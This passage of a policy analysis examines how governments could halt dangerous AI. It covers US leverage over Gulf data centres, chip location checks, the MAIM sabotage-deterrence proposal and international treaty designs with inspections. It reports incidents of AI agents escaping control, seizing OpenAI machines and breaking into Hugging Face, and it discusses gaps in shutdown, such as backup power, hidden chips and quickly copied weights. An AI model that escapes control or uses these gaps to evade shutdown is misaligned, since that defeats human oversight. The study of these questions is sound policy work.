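The US government might want to stop a model that the UAE wanted to keep running, perhaps because Emirati ministries relied on it. If an American company operated the model, Washington could press the company to shut it down, which could happen within hours if the company cooperated. If G42 operated it, Washington would have to threaten to block future chip shipments. Epoch AI projects that only an eighth of the computing power planned for Stargate UAE will be in place this December, so an export freeze could deprive G42 of the other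 seven-eighths. The threat might change Emirati policy over months, but the model could keep running in the meantime.

If the UAE decided that an American model was dangerous, it could cut the cluster's power while OpenAI was still asking for time to investigate. State-backed bodies plan the country's electricity generation and transmission, and the US government could not turn the power back on. Abu Dhabi would still hesitate, because the US government could respond by delaying the next chip export licence and a shutdown could interrupt the Emirati government's own work. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says that the finished cluster will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to advanced models.

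Remote access could also become a subject of dispute. Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026) reports that Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the Emirati government's head of cyber security, argued in November that the country must secure its data centres as "sovereign assets" and extend that protection to every vendor with remote access. This is sensible advice, since an engineer's stolen password could expose the whole site. But if the UAE required its approval for each remote session, OpenAI's engineers might have to wait for an official in Abu Dhabi before stopping an agent.

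### Location checks and remote switches

The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, is meant to let the US government know where exported chips are. It would require advanced chips sent abroad to carry or come with some means of detecting diversion. Companies might comply through inspections, sworn declarations or automatic location signals, depending on what the Commerce Department chose.

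In one common design for location signals, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Abu Dhabi, that chip cannot be in China. The method works only if the chip signs its reply with a secret key that nobody has copied to another machine.

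In March, the chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account.

Some location checks are already in use. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 chips. On 30 November, the company said it would require some specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the software so that the Commerce Department could audit where their chips were. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

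In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the package. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee approved in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. She also criticises the bill for allowing "periodic" audits, since a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence.

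In an incident, location checks would mainly help responders find the chips involved. If a harmful model was running on rented chips somewhere in the Gulf, the US government could use an up-to-date register to identify which site to ask about, but not which customer was running the model. The checks could not disable the chips. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any.

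Foster wants to go further next year with a bill that would require operating licences for advanced chips. Each chip would have to verify its licence before it connected. The US government could then stop a chip abroad by refusing to renew its licence, but a chip with a 30-day licence might run for up to a month after the decision. Daily renewals would shorten the delay to a day, but a fault in the licensing system could then shut down innocent customers' chips around the world. Gulf governments would also have good reason to reject a foreign off switch in machines that their own ministries use.

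### The other supplier states

Nvidia depends on factories and toolmakers outside the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan with machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. None of these four governments could stop an AI agent running in Abu Dhabi. If Taiwan halted exports, G42 would not notice a shortage until the shipments already on their way had arrived.

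China's case suggests that the same countries can hold back a whole industry over several years by denying it one component. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. This is a forecast, though, and Chinese companies have every reason to develop substitutes.

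Huawei's low output also strengthens the American position in the Gulf. The UAE would worry less about losing Nvidia's chips if it could buy equivalent Chinese ones, but Huawei has few to spare. An American refusal to sell chips matters more to the UAE because the Netherlands, Japan and others have limited Huawei's output by restricting China's access to chipmaking tools.

The Match Act, also attached to the defence bill, would press those allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). American officials would negotiate first and then impose controls that apply to companies abroad. ASML and other companies would need American permission to service restricted machines already in China, whereas an earlier version of the bill would have banned them from doing so.

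A ban on servicing chipmaking machines would work faster than a ban on selling new ones, because the machines need regular maintenance. But it would slow chip factories rather than data centres, and it would be expensive for the allies. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year. The Dutch government would find it hard to risk that income over an incident at a foreign data centre, unless the incident was very serious or the US government forced it to act.

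### American influence and Gulf leverage

Soliman argues that chip exports keep the Gulf "anchored to the American technology stack". They also let American companies serve customers in Asia and Africa from data centres that the US government has approved, and give other countries a reason to choose American technology over Chinese. The UAE's promise to cut its AI ties with China is some evidence for this view, because Washington would have had less to offer in return without the chips.

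CNAS similarly concludes that a country that builds its own data centres to escape American cloud companies still depends on American hardware. It found Nvidia's chips in 45% of the infrastructure schemes among the 185 government-backed projects. But the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31% to 37% since April 2026, so governments are trying to reduce that dependence.

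The opposing argument is that American companies will come to depend on their hosts. Gulf funds already help pay for AI infrastructure in the United States. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Emirati state oil company ADNOC announced a multi-year partnership with OpenAI and G42 on 2 November. If OpenAI comes to rely on Abu Dhabi for computing power, investment and customers, it will have reason to lobby Washington against punishing G42. The US government might then face opposition from its own leading developer to using its legal power to stop exports.

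Both arguments are plausible, but at different stages of construction. The US government has the most bargaining power before it approves a shipment, much as Australia does before it approves a data centre. Once the chips are running, the host controls the site, and US influence depends on the host's need for more chips, replacements and technical support. Older chips lose their commercial value quickly, so Gulf governments will need new ones for years, and US influence would decline slowly rather than end on delivery.

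To prepare for incidents, the US government could make the next batch of export licences conditional on each campus having a contact on duty around the clock, keeping its machine logs for a fixed period and isolating a named customer's machines when both governments ask. G42 and Humain would probably accept these terms more easily than a remote off switch, because the Gulf authorities would still carry out any shutdown. In return, the UAE and Saudi Arabia could ask for prompt warning whenever an American developer lost control of a model running on their territory.

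## The proposal to deter dangerous AI projects by threat of sabotage

Sabotage would be a faster way to influence a data centre in another country than withholding chips. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage could stop the great powers from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

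### The argument and its ladder

If only one state controlled superintelligence, it could develop new weapons much faster than its rivals and might be able to disable their nuclear forces. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use the technology peacefully, and they would also be in danger if the project escaped its makers' control. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems close to achieving dominance or escaping control. If every government expects this, each has a reason to hold back its own projects.

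In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) concentrate on "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. A small lead could then quickly become an overwhelming one. They think states would be tempted to sabotage such a project whether or not anyone endorsed the idea. They want governments to discuss in advance what would provoke sabotage and to escalate in steps, which they argue would be more stable than the unstructured pre-emptive attacks they otherwise expect.

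| Step | What location changes |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Little, since spies can work through networks and staff in many countries |
| Covert sabotage | The saboteur may need access to the site or one of its suppliers |
| Open cyberattack | Little, unless the operator has isolated the machines |
| Physical attack on data centres | The site must be within range, and its host becomes a party to the conflict |
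| Wider hostilities | The targets may have nothing to do with AI |

The lower steps give the rival a chance to back down before a missile strike. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* describes a report by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, that lays out similar options for the United States if China took the lead. Despite the headline, Stokes presents bombing as the last and most dangerous option.

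The first step of the argument is open to dispute. The political scientist James Fearon, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. But Rendall and colleagues point out that unfounded fears of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly warns that America's adversaries may be tempted to start a preventive conflict, even though it is deeply uncertain whether AI can deliver lasting dominance.

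### How geography affects the threat

Saboteurs need a target they can find and reach. Frontier data centres are at fixed, known addresses and draw hundreds of megawatts (Help Net Security, *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, 2026). Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such sites are too large and give off too much heat to move underground easily.

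The number of targets is a bigger problem. Destroying all of the roughly 60 large sites in the dataset Liang reported on would leave nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute intact. The remaining machines might be too scattered to train the largest models efficiently, but they could run existing models. Sabotage is therefore better suited to interrupting training than to stopping a finished model, and it could do very little about an open-weight one.

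If the data centre is in a third country, that country suffers the attack. A Chinese strike on an American cluster in Abu Dhabi would endanger Emirati lives over a project that the UAE might not know about. An attacker might still prefer that target to one in Texas, expecting a weaker American response. Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites showed that cheap drones can hit such buildings, but they happened during a war, so they are weak evidence about deterrence in peacetime.

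When a project's compute is in another country, a rival can also peacefully ask that country to shut the site down. This option benefits the United States more than China. More than a fifth of the compute available to Chinese developers is abroad, where Washington can put pressure on host countries, cloud companies and chip suppliers. Most of the compute American developers use is in the United States, so China would have to attack American territory to destroy it.

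Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to build data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. This would make the threat of sabotage more believable, but governments would have to make their most valuable sites easier for an enemy to attack. An attack on a remote site could also disrupt distant banks and hospitals that rely on it.

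Better security at AI projects could make the situation more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (Delaney) suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI developers. This would have a serious drawback, because weak security also helps criminals steal model weights.

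### Who could make the threat

The United States, China and Russia are the most likely to make a credible threat against a superpower's project. All three have the intelligence services and cyber forces to disrupt such a project, and the missiles to destroy its buildings. Delaney suggests that Russia may have the strongest motive because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. China might prefer to copy American models and stay close behind. Britain and France also have capable cyber forces, but they are unlikely to threaten American data centres while they rely on the United States for defence.

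Most other states cannot make such a threat. Australia could not have used one to protect its Medicare portal. But it and many others would suffer from a war between the superpowers or a long interruption to cloud services.

Delaney breaks the prediction into three conditional steps, taking China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down. These are personal judgments, and multiplying them gives about a 25% chance of the whole sequence, even though Delaney finds the logic of sabotage strong.

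### Detection and thresholds

Satellite images can show a government where a data centre is, but not what the models inside are learning. *Refining MAIM*, an April 2025 essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do. A model trained to write software may also become better at AI research, and engineers can extend its abilities after training. In June 2026, OpenAI's own staff saw their AI agents' message board and did not grasp its importance, so foreign spies could easily misread what they found.

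*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that this is circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten sabotage until it knows that a rival has crossed a line, and it needs the inspections to know that. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies will spy on AI projects anyway and that most developers' security is lax. Both claims may be true, but stolen documents will not show whether a project has crossed a line when the developer itself cannot tell.

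Fully automated AI research is also difficult to use as a threshold, because a developer can approach it in small steps. Rendall and colleagues write that AI coding agents arguably already show the early stages of AI self-improvement. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line, noting that no one has taken down the American power grid by cyberattack, although Washington has never specified exactly what would provoke a nuclear response. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas two governments could disagree for months about whether an AI laboratory still had enough humans in charge.

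This uncertainty makes timing hard. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary from the research organisation RAND, warns of a premature attack based on poor intelligence. Abecassis worries instead that recursion could take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that bad intelligence would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is fair, but a government that has prepared its sabotage in advance can still act on a false alarm faster than one that has not.

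### What sabotage would achieve

A developer can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy. MIRI also notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but did not stop it. These exercises are weak evidence, since players' choices depend on the rules and on who is playing.

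Rehman and colleagues add that a state that stops voluntarily loses its project, which is about what it would lose in a successful attack. The threat may therefore give it little reason to stop. Suppose a government values completing the project at V, expects sabotage to succeed with probability p, and would suffer harm C beyond the loss of the project if sabotage succeeded. Continuing is then worth (1 − p)V − pC more than stopping. If C is zero, the government does better by continuing whenever sabotage might fail. To remove that advantage, C must be at least as large as V if sabotage works half the time, or a quarter of V if it works four times out of five.

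If sabotage is less reliable, the saboteur has to threaten more punishment to deter an AI project, which means threatening things other than the project itself. MIRI regards this as much more dangerous than blocking the project, because the other side is more likely to retaliate. Delaney thinks China may fear a fierce response to strikes on American soil, especially if the US government has publicly promised one.

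In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that MAIM would repeat the success of nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on disrupting a project beforehand rather than on retaliation, and does not require identifying the saboteur. They also say it could be useful even if it didn't stop a determined state, because that state would have to spend money on protection, might choose a less risky way to develop AI, and would reveal more about its intentions if it ignored every warning. This claim is more plausible than the original one, but it would mean a slower and more expensive race rather than restraint.

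Some critics have proposed changes or alternatives. MIRI would put the threshold much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily. That would delay many harmless uses of AI. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to restrict progress. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves see sabotage as a temporary arrangement until governments can verify each other's conduct through inspections and checks on chip locations.

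### Accidental incidents

The threat of sabotage can influence a government's decision to run a dangerous project, but accidents are not deliberate. It might discourage the recklessness that leads to them, for example by making a government check how its companies test agents. It would not have helped with a risk that OpenAI's staff had failed to recognise.

Once an AI agent has escaped, the developer's home state usually wants to stop it as much as everyone else does. Attacking the developer's data centre could destroy the transcripts and disable the engineers' controls while copies of the agent kept running elsewhere. Logs would help the home state more, as would other governments isolating machines on their territory.

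Even a home government may struggle to shut down a runaway AI agent by force. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, find that American officials could not lawfully cut its electricity quickly enough. They might not know where it was running, and on-site backup power kept data centres going when the grid connection failed in two recent events. If the companies refused to act, the government would realistically need a court order. A foreign saboteur would not wait for a court order, but would face the same problems with location and backup power.

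Preparing for sabotage would also make accidents harder to interpret. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents took full control of a group of the company's own machines. If American officials had been expecting covert Chinese sabotage, they might have blamed China first. Warnings through the planned incident channel would be harder to believe if both governments were secretly attacking each other's laboratories.

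### The law on force and countermeasures

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice advised that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. Merely threatening to bomb a data centre could therefore break the Charter. The main exceptions are self-defence against an armed attack and action the Security Council has authorised. The United States, China and Russia each have a veto on the Council, so each can block any authorisation of force against itself.

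Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. The UN Charter permits self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Many governments also accept a right to act against an imminent attack, but training a powerful model is at most preparation for one. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, saying that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Similar condemnation may not deter a government that fears for its survival, but it could drive away that government's allies.

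Most of the lower steps on the escalation ladder fall outside the ban on the use of force. International law has no general prohibition on peacetime espionage. Many governments treat a cyberattack as a use of force if its effects resemble those of a bomb, and a less damaging cyberattack may still violate another state's sovereignty.

A state can sometimes excuse a lesser breach of international law as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that responds to another state's earlier breach. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a countermeasure must be proportionate, must aim to make the responsible state comply with its obligations, and cannot involve force. The injured state must normally demand compliance first, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. No general rule of international law forbids a state to develop superintelligence,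 so a rival would usually have no earlier breach to respond to.

An accident might give the injured state legal grounds to respond. The International Court of Justice held in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. If the US government knew that an American AI agent was damaging Kenyan hospitals and did nothing, Kenya could argue that the United States had broken this duty. Kenya would need evidence of what officials knew, because a company's conduct does not automatically count as its government's. Even then, it could take only non-forcible measures against the United States, and none against a host state that had done nothing wrong.

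The 2001 articles also allow a state to plead necessity when breaking a rule is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. The plea fits a runaway agent better than a rival's training project, but the act must not seriously harm another state's essential interests, and lawyers dispute whether necessity can ever excuse force. Valid consent from the state concerned would avoid most of these difficulties. If the UAE asked American engineers to disable a cluster in Abu Dhabi, the engineers could do so without violating Emirati sovereignty, and the UAE could make sure they disconnected the right machines.

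## Treaties that need both the United States and China

States can also consent in advance, by treaty. A government could agree now to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres and to stop a project that others judged too dangerous, so that states would not have to negotiate the terms during an emergency. Three proposals from 2024 and 2025 describe what such a treaty might contain. Each would regulate models by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. Models trained with more computation are usually more capable, so the amount of FLOP is a rough proxy for danger.

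Two of the three proposals need both the United States and China from the start, but the third proposal's author expects it to begin without China.

### An agency backed by chip controls

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The IAEA, founded in 1957, sets safeguards for nuclear facilities and inspects them. The NPT of 1968 gave states a strong reason to accept those safeguards, because it restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not comply.

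A developer planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times what OpenAI's GPT-4 needed, would notify its own government and assess the risks, and might eventually need the government's approval to begin. The agency would make these national rules consistent and check that members enforced them. It would start by comparing companies' conduct with their published promises, then add remote checks that do not reveal what a customer is computing, and finally visit the largest data centres. Belfield expects this to take years or decades. The IAEA agreed its template inspection rules some 13 years after its founding.

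National regulators would have to halt a training run, because the agency could not do so itself. If a country did not comply with the safeguards, the other members would stop selling it advanced chips. Belfield thinks this threat would work even on a country that already had plenty of advanced chips, because each generation soon falls behind the next.

The chip agreement needs only a few active members (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea), since they control the supply chain. Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely than one with it, because of antagonism between the United States and China, Chinese objections to American chip controls, and fears of Chinese espionage. He points out that the agreement would at least let China regain access to chips by accepting verification.

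The plan could work well on a country like the UAE, which imports its chips and wants more. It would do much less about an incident in China, which makes some of its own chips. The plan also depends on national rules that no longer exist. When Belfield wrote, an executive order required American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### A pause with conditions

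In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals that researchers and campaigners had published since 2023. Most relied on a compute threshold, but the suggested levels ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that leaves the threshold to AI safety institutes, which could revise it and add other measures of risk.

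Above the threshold, auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and risk management. Safety institutes or other public bodies would test the model periodically during development, with access to its inner workings, while accredited private firms could audit security and risk management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, member governments would have to ensure the developer paused work on the model. The treaty is conditional in that large training runs could continue as long as the institutes were satisfied.

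This design is the closest of the three to an incident response, because an agent's escape would be good evidence of unacceptable risk. But the treaty relies heavily on the institutes. An institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, so governments would have to accept each other's results. China would have to trust the American testing centre even though the White House has interfered in its work. China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although other researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work.

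The tests are also immature. Britain's institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, and small changes to a test's wording can alter the result. Two institutes could therefore study the same model honestly and disagree about whether to pause it.

Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective and should ideally cover military models. It sets no fixed penalty for staying out. They consider trade and a share in AI's benefits the most promising incentives for joining, so a non-member would mainly lose those.

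### A ban with inspectors from both countries

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. The draft agreement would stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable, for decades if necessary, but people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, think that developers are not on track to keep superintelligence under control and that this could lead to human extinction.

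The draft treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of the compute GPT-4 needed, and limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. Developers would need written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and either side could refuse. Within 120 days, every set of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The draft also restricts research into training methods that need less compute and into better AI chips, because these would let developers make more dangerous models within the same limits.

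A technical body could order a pause if a monitored training run showed worrying abilities. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would sit above this body, and either country could veto its decisions. Taken literally, either government could prevent the other's training run from starting, but could also protect its own run from a pause order. The veto therefore makes it easier to block a run before it starts than to pause it afterwards, when the danger may be greater.

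Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. They could also impose sanctions on a country that pursued superintelligence and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its facilities. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. The treaty therefore has to begin with the United States and China and eventually include every country that could develop superintelligence.

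| | Agency and chip agreement | Conditional treaty | Superintelligence ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A planned frontier training run | A model above the threshold that the institutes judge too risky | Training or research beyond the limits |
| Threshold | 10²⁶ FLOP, rising over time | Set by safety institutes | Monitoring above 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ |
| Inspectors | The agency's auditors | Safety institutes and accredited firms, possibly an international body | American and Chinese inspectors, with a joint technical body |
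| Who can order a halt | National regulators | Member governments, on the institutes' findings | The technical body, unless Washington or Beijing vetoes it |
| What non-members lose | Advanced chips | Shared benefits, perhaps trade | Chips and chipmaking equipment; they also risk sanctions or attack |
| Who must join first | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | The United States and China | The United States and China |

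### How much compute a treaty would cover

Epoch AI's estimates give the United States about 75% of the world's AI compute, China about 15% and everyone else about 10%. Multiplying a country's share by Stanford HAI's total for the end of 2025, 17.07 million H100-equivalents, gives the amount of compute that a treaty would miss if that country stayed out.

| Who stays out | Share covered | H100-equivalents outside |
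|---|---|---|
| Everyone except the United States and China | 90% | 1.7 million |
| China | 85% | 2.6 million |
| The United States | 25% | 12.8 million |
| The United States and China | 10% | 15.4 million |

The United States is essential to how much compute a treaty covers, and China is much less so. A treaty among all countries except China would cover nearly as much compute as one between only the United States and China.

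But training a dangerous system takes only one large enough cluster. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at a realistic speed would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same speed, 10,000 H100s, or 0.06% of the world's total, would take a little over a day and could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months. A treaty that covered 99.9% of all AI compute would still leave out about 17,000 H100-equivalents, enough for either training run.

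Running a finished model takes even less compute. If one copy needs 30 chips, a cluster of 10,000 can run more than 300 copies. To contain a model, a government therefore needs to know the size of the largest cluster outside the treaty and whether its owner has the model's weights. If China did not join, it would be a serious gap on both counts, because it has 2.6 million H100-equivalents and developers who can train such models themselves.

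Coverage still limits how many copies of a model an outsider can run at once and how quickly it can train a successor. It also makes losing access to the members' chips a greater threat.

Belfield disagrees with Scher and colleagues about chips that are already in use. Belfield focuses on new chips, arguing that an outsider with old ones will soon be unable to compete at the frontier. Scher and colleagues respond to this kind of argument by saying that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if they become a small share of the world's stock. Their argument is stronger for incidents, because an old chip can run a stolen or open-weight model even if its owner can't compete at the frontier.

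The unmonitored amount would also have to shrink over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years. Their draft therefore restricts research. This restriction is probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because a few people with ordinary computers can develop new methods.

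### What inspectors can and cannot check

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could easily locate sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Governments can therefore expect to find most sites that could train a frontier model, but not every site that could run a few copies of one.

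At a declared site, inspectors can check serial numbers, seal equipment, install cameras, and measure power, heat and network traffic. Training usually requires chips to exchange much more data than running a model does, so connecting them with slower cables can prevent large training runs while the site continues to serve customers. Inspectors can also ask the operator what its chips have been running and rerun a sample to check that the results match. Belfield describes a remote check in which an auditor sends a puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a late reply may mean that a chip is busy with an undeclared training run.

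Inspectors can learn little from these methods about what a permitted model is being used for. Scher and colleagues write that it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an existing one is not doing something dangerous. In 2025 they thought this mattered less because existing models did not seem capable of greatly speeding up the creation of superintelligence. But a model can cause an incident long before it can do that. An inspector measuring power use might not have been able to distinguish the agents that broke into Hugging Face from any other work.

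Inspectors also cannot prove that a country has no hidden chips. Even by Epoch AI's lowest estimate, enough chips have been smuggled into China for 29 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. China would have similar worries about secret American facilities. Military sites are even harder to check, and MIRI's draft would allow foreign inspectors less access to them.

Chips that report their own activity could help, but Scher and colleagues expect that making them secure against determined governments would take another two to five years, plus time to replace or adapt the chips already in use. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial records as the most feasible form of verification, followed by remote sensing, inspections and, last, checks built into the hardware. Finding out what chips are doing requires the harder methods, because the easier ones mostly help locate the chips.

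Inspectors could verify only part of an emergency halt. If they were already posted at a declared data centre, they could confirm within minutes that the operator had switched off the right machines. This would be an improvement on the present, since each government would have a witness it trusted in the building. But the inspectors could not confirm that no copy of the model was running elsewhere.

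Inspecting an undeclared site would take much longer. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would first have to agree to a surprise inspection, and the country concerned would then have 24 hours to admit inspectors. Officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime, but model weights can also be sent out over a network. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each is about one terabyte, which takes around 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

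The draft's procedure for disputes is slower still. A government accused of breaking the treaty has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If July's attack had hit a foreign company and that company's government had complained on the first day, the explanation could have arrived three days after the agents had finished. A treaty designed to prevent dangerous training would need a separate, faster rule for incidents, such as an automatic duty to isolate a named cluster before disputing the complaint.

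### Common ground on thresholds

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) first published by Forbes, is more hopeful about agreement. GCSP is a foundation that trains officials and diplomats. The article finds that governments worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape their operators' control. It also finds that several governments are moving towards a threshold of about 10²⁶ FLOP. South Korea's AI law uses roughly that figure as a reference point, a Chinese standards body has suggested a special tier near it, and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress aims for a similar threshold.

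GCSP argues that countries usually begin with narrow, practical measures and build larger institutions on them later. Nuclear safety and civil aviation broadly developed that way. But these governments agree mainly that somebody should test the most capable models, and each would do the testing at home. That does not commit any of them to letting a rival's officials into its data centres. The shared threshold is also 100 times higher than the level at which MIRI would ban training.

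### Ratification and the US Senate

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. If all 100 vote, that means 67, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, although the United States had already stopped testing. A president can make a lesser agreement without the Senate, but a successor can drop it just as easily, and China's government would know that. The current administration would probably not propose a strong treaty, given Trump's opposition to global regulation of AI.

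American companies would lobby too. Belfield recalls that the pharmaceutical industry opposed inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets. AI developers have similar secrets, and MIRI's draft would require them to show inspectors all the code and data for any monitored training run.

AI developers can also change their methods before a treaty is ratified. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, one of MIRI's main models, in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997. If training became three times more efficient each year, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP after a four-year delay would match one that needed 81 times as much at the start. The technical body could lower the limit, but it would not exist until the treaty created it.

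### Chinese objections to chip controls

China would be unlikely to join a treaty that looked like a permanent version of the American export controls. Belfield builds his proposed agreement directly on those controls, which began in October 2022, and he accepts that the agreement might seem antagonistic. China would be applying for access to an industry run by the United States and its allies, on terms it had not written.

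MIRI's draft offers China a better bargain on chip imports. Members could generally buy AI chips from each other, so China could import the chips that the United States now denies it, provided that inspectors monitored their use. But sales of chipmaking equipment would need the approval of the whole Executive Council, which gives the United States a veto, and the draft also restricts research into making AI chips. China would therefore lose much of its chance to catch up in chip production, while the United States and its allies would still have the factories if relations later broke down.

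The United States would also make a large concession. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would require it to give up its lead in AI. Each government would thus have to give up what it now regards as its best protection against the other, which for the United States is its lead in models and for China is its effort to make its own chips.

### What the United Nations can do

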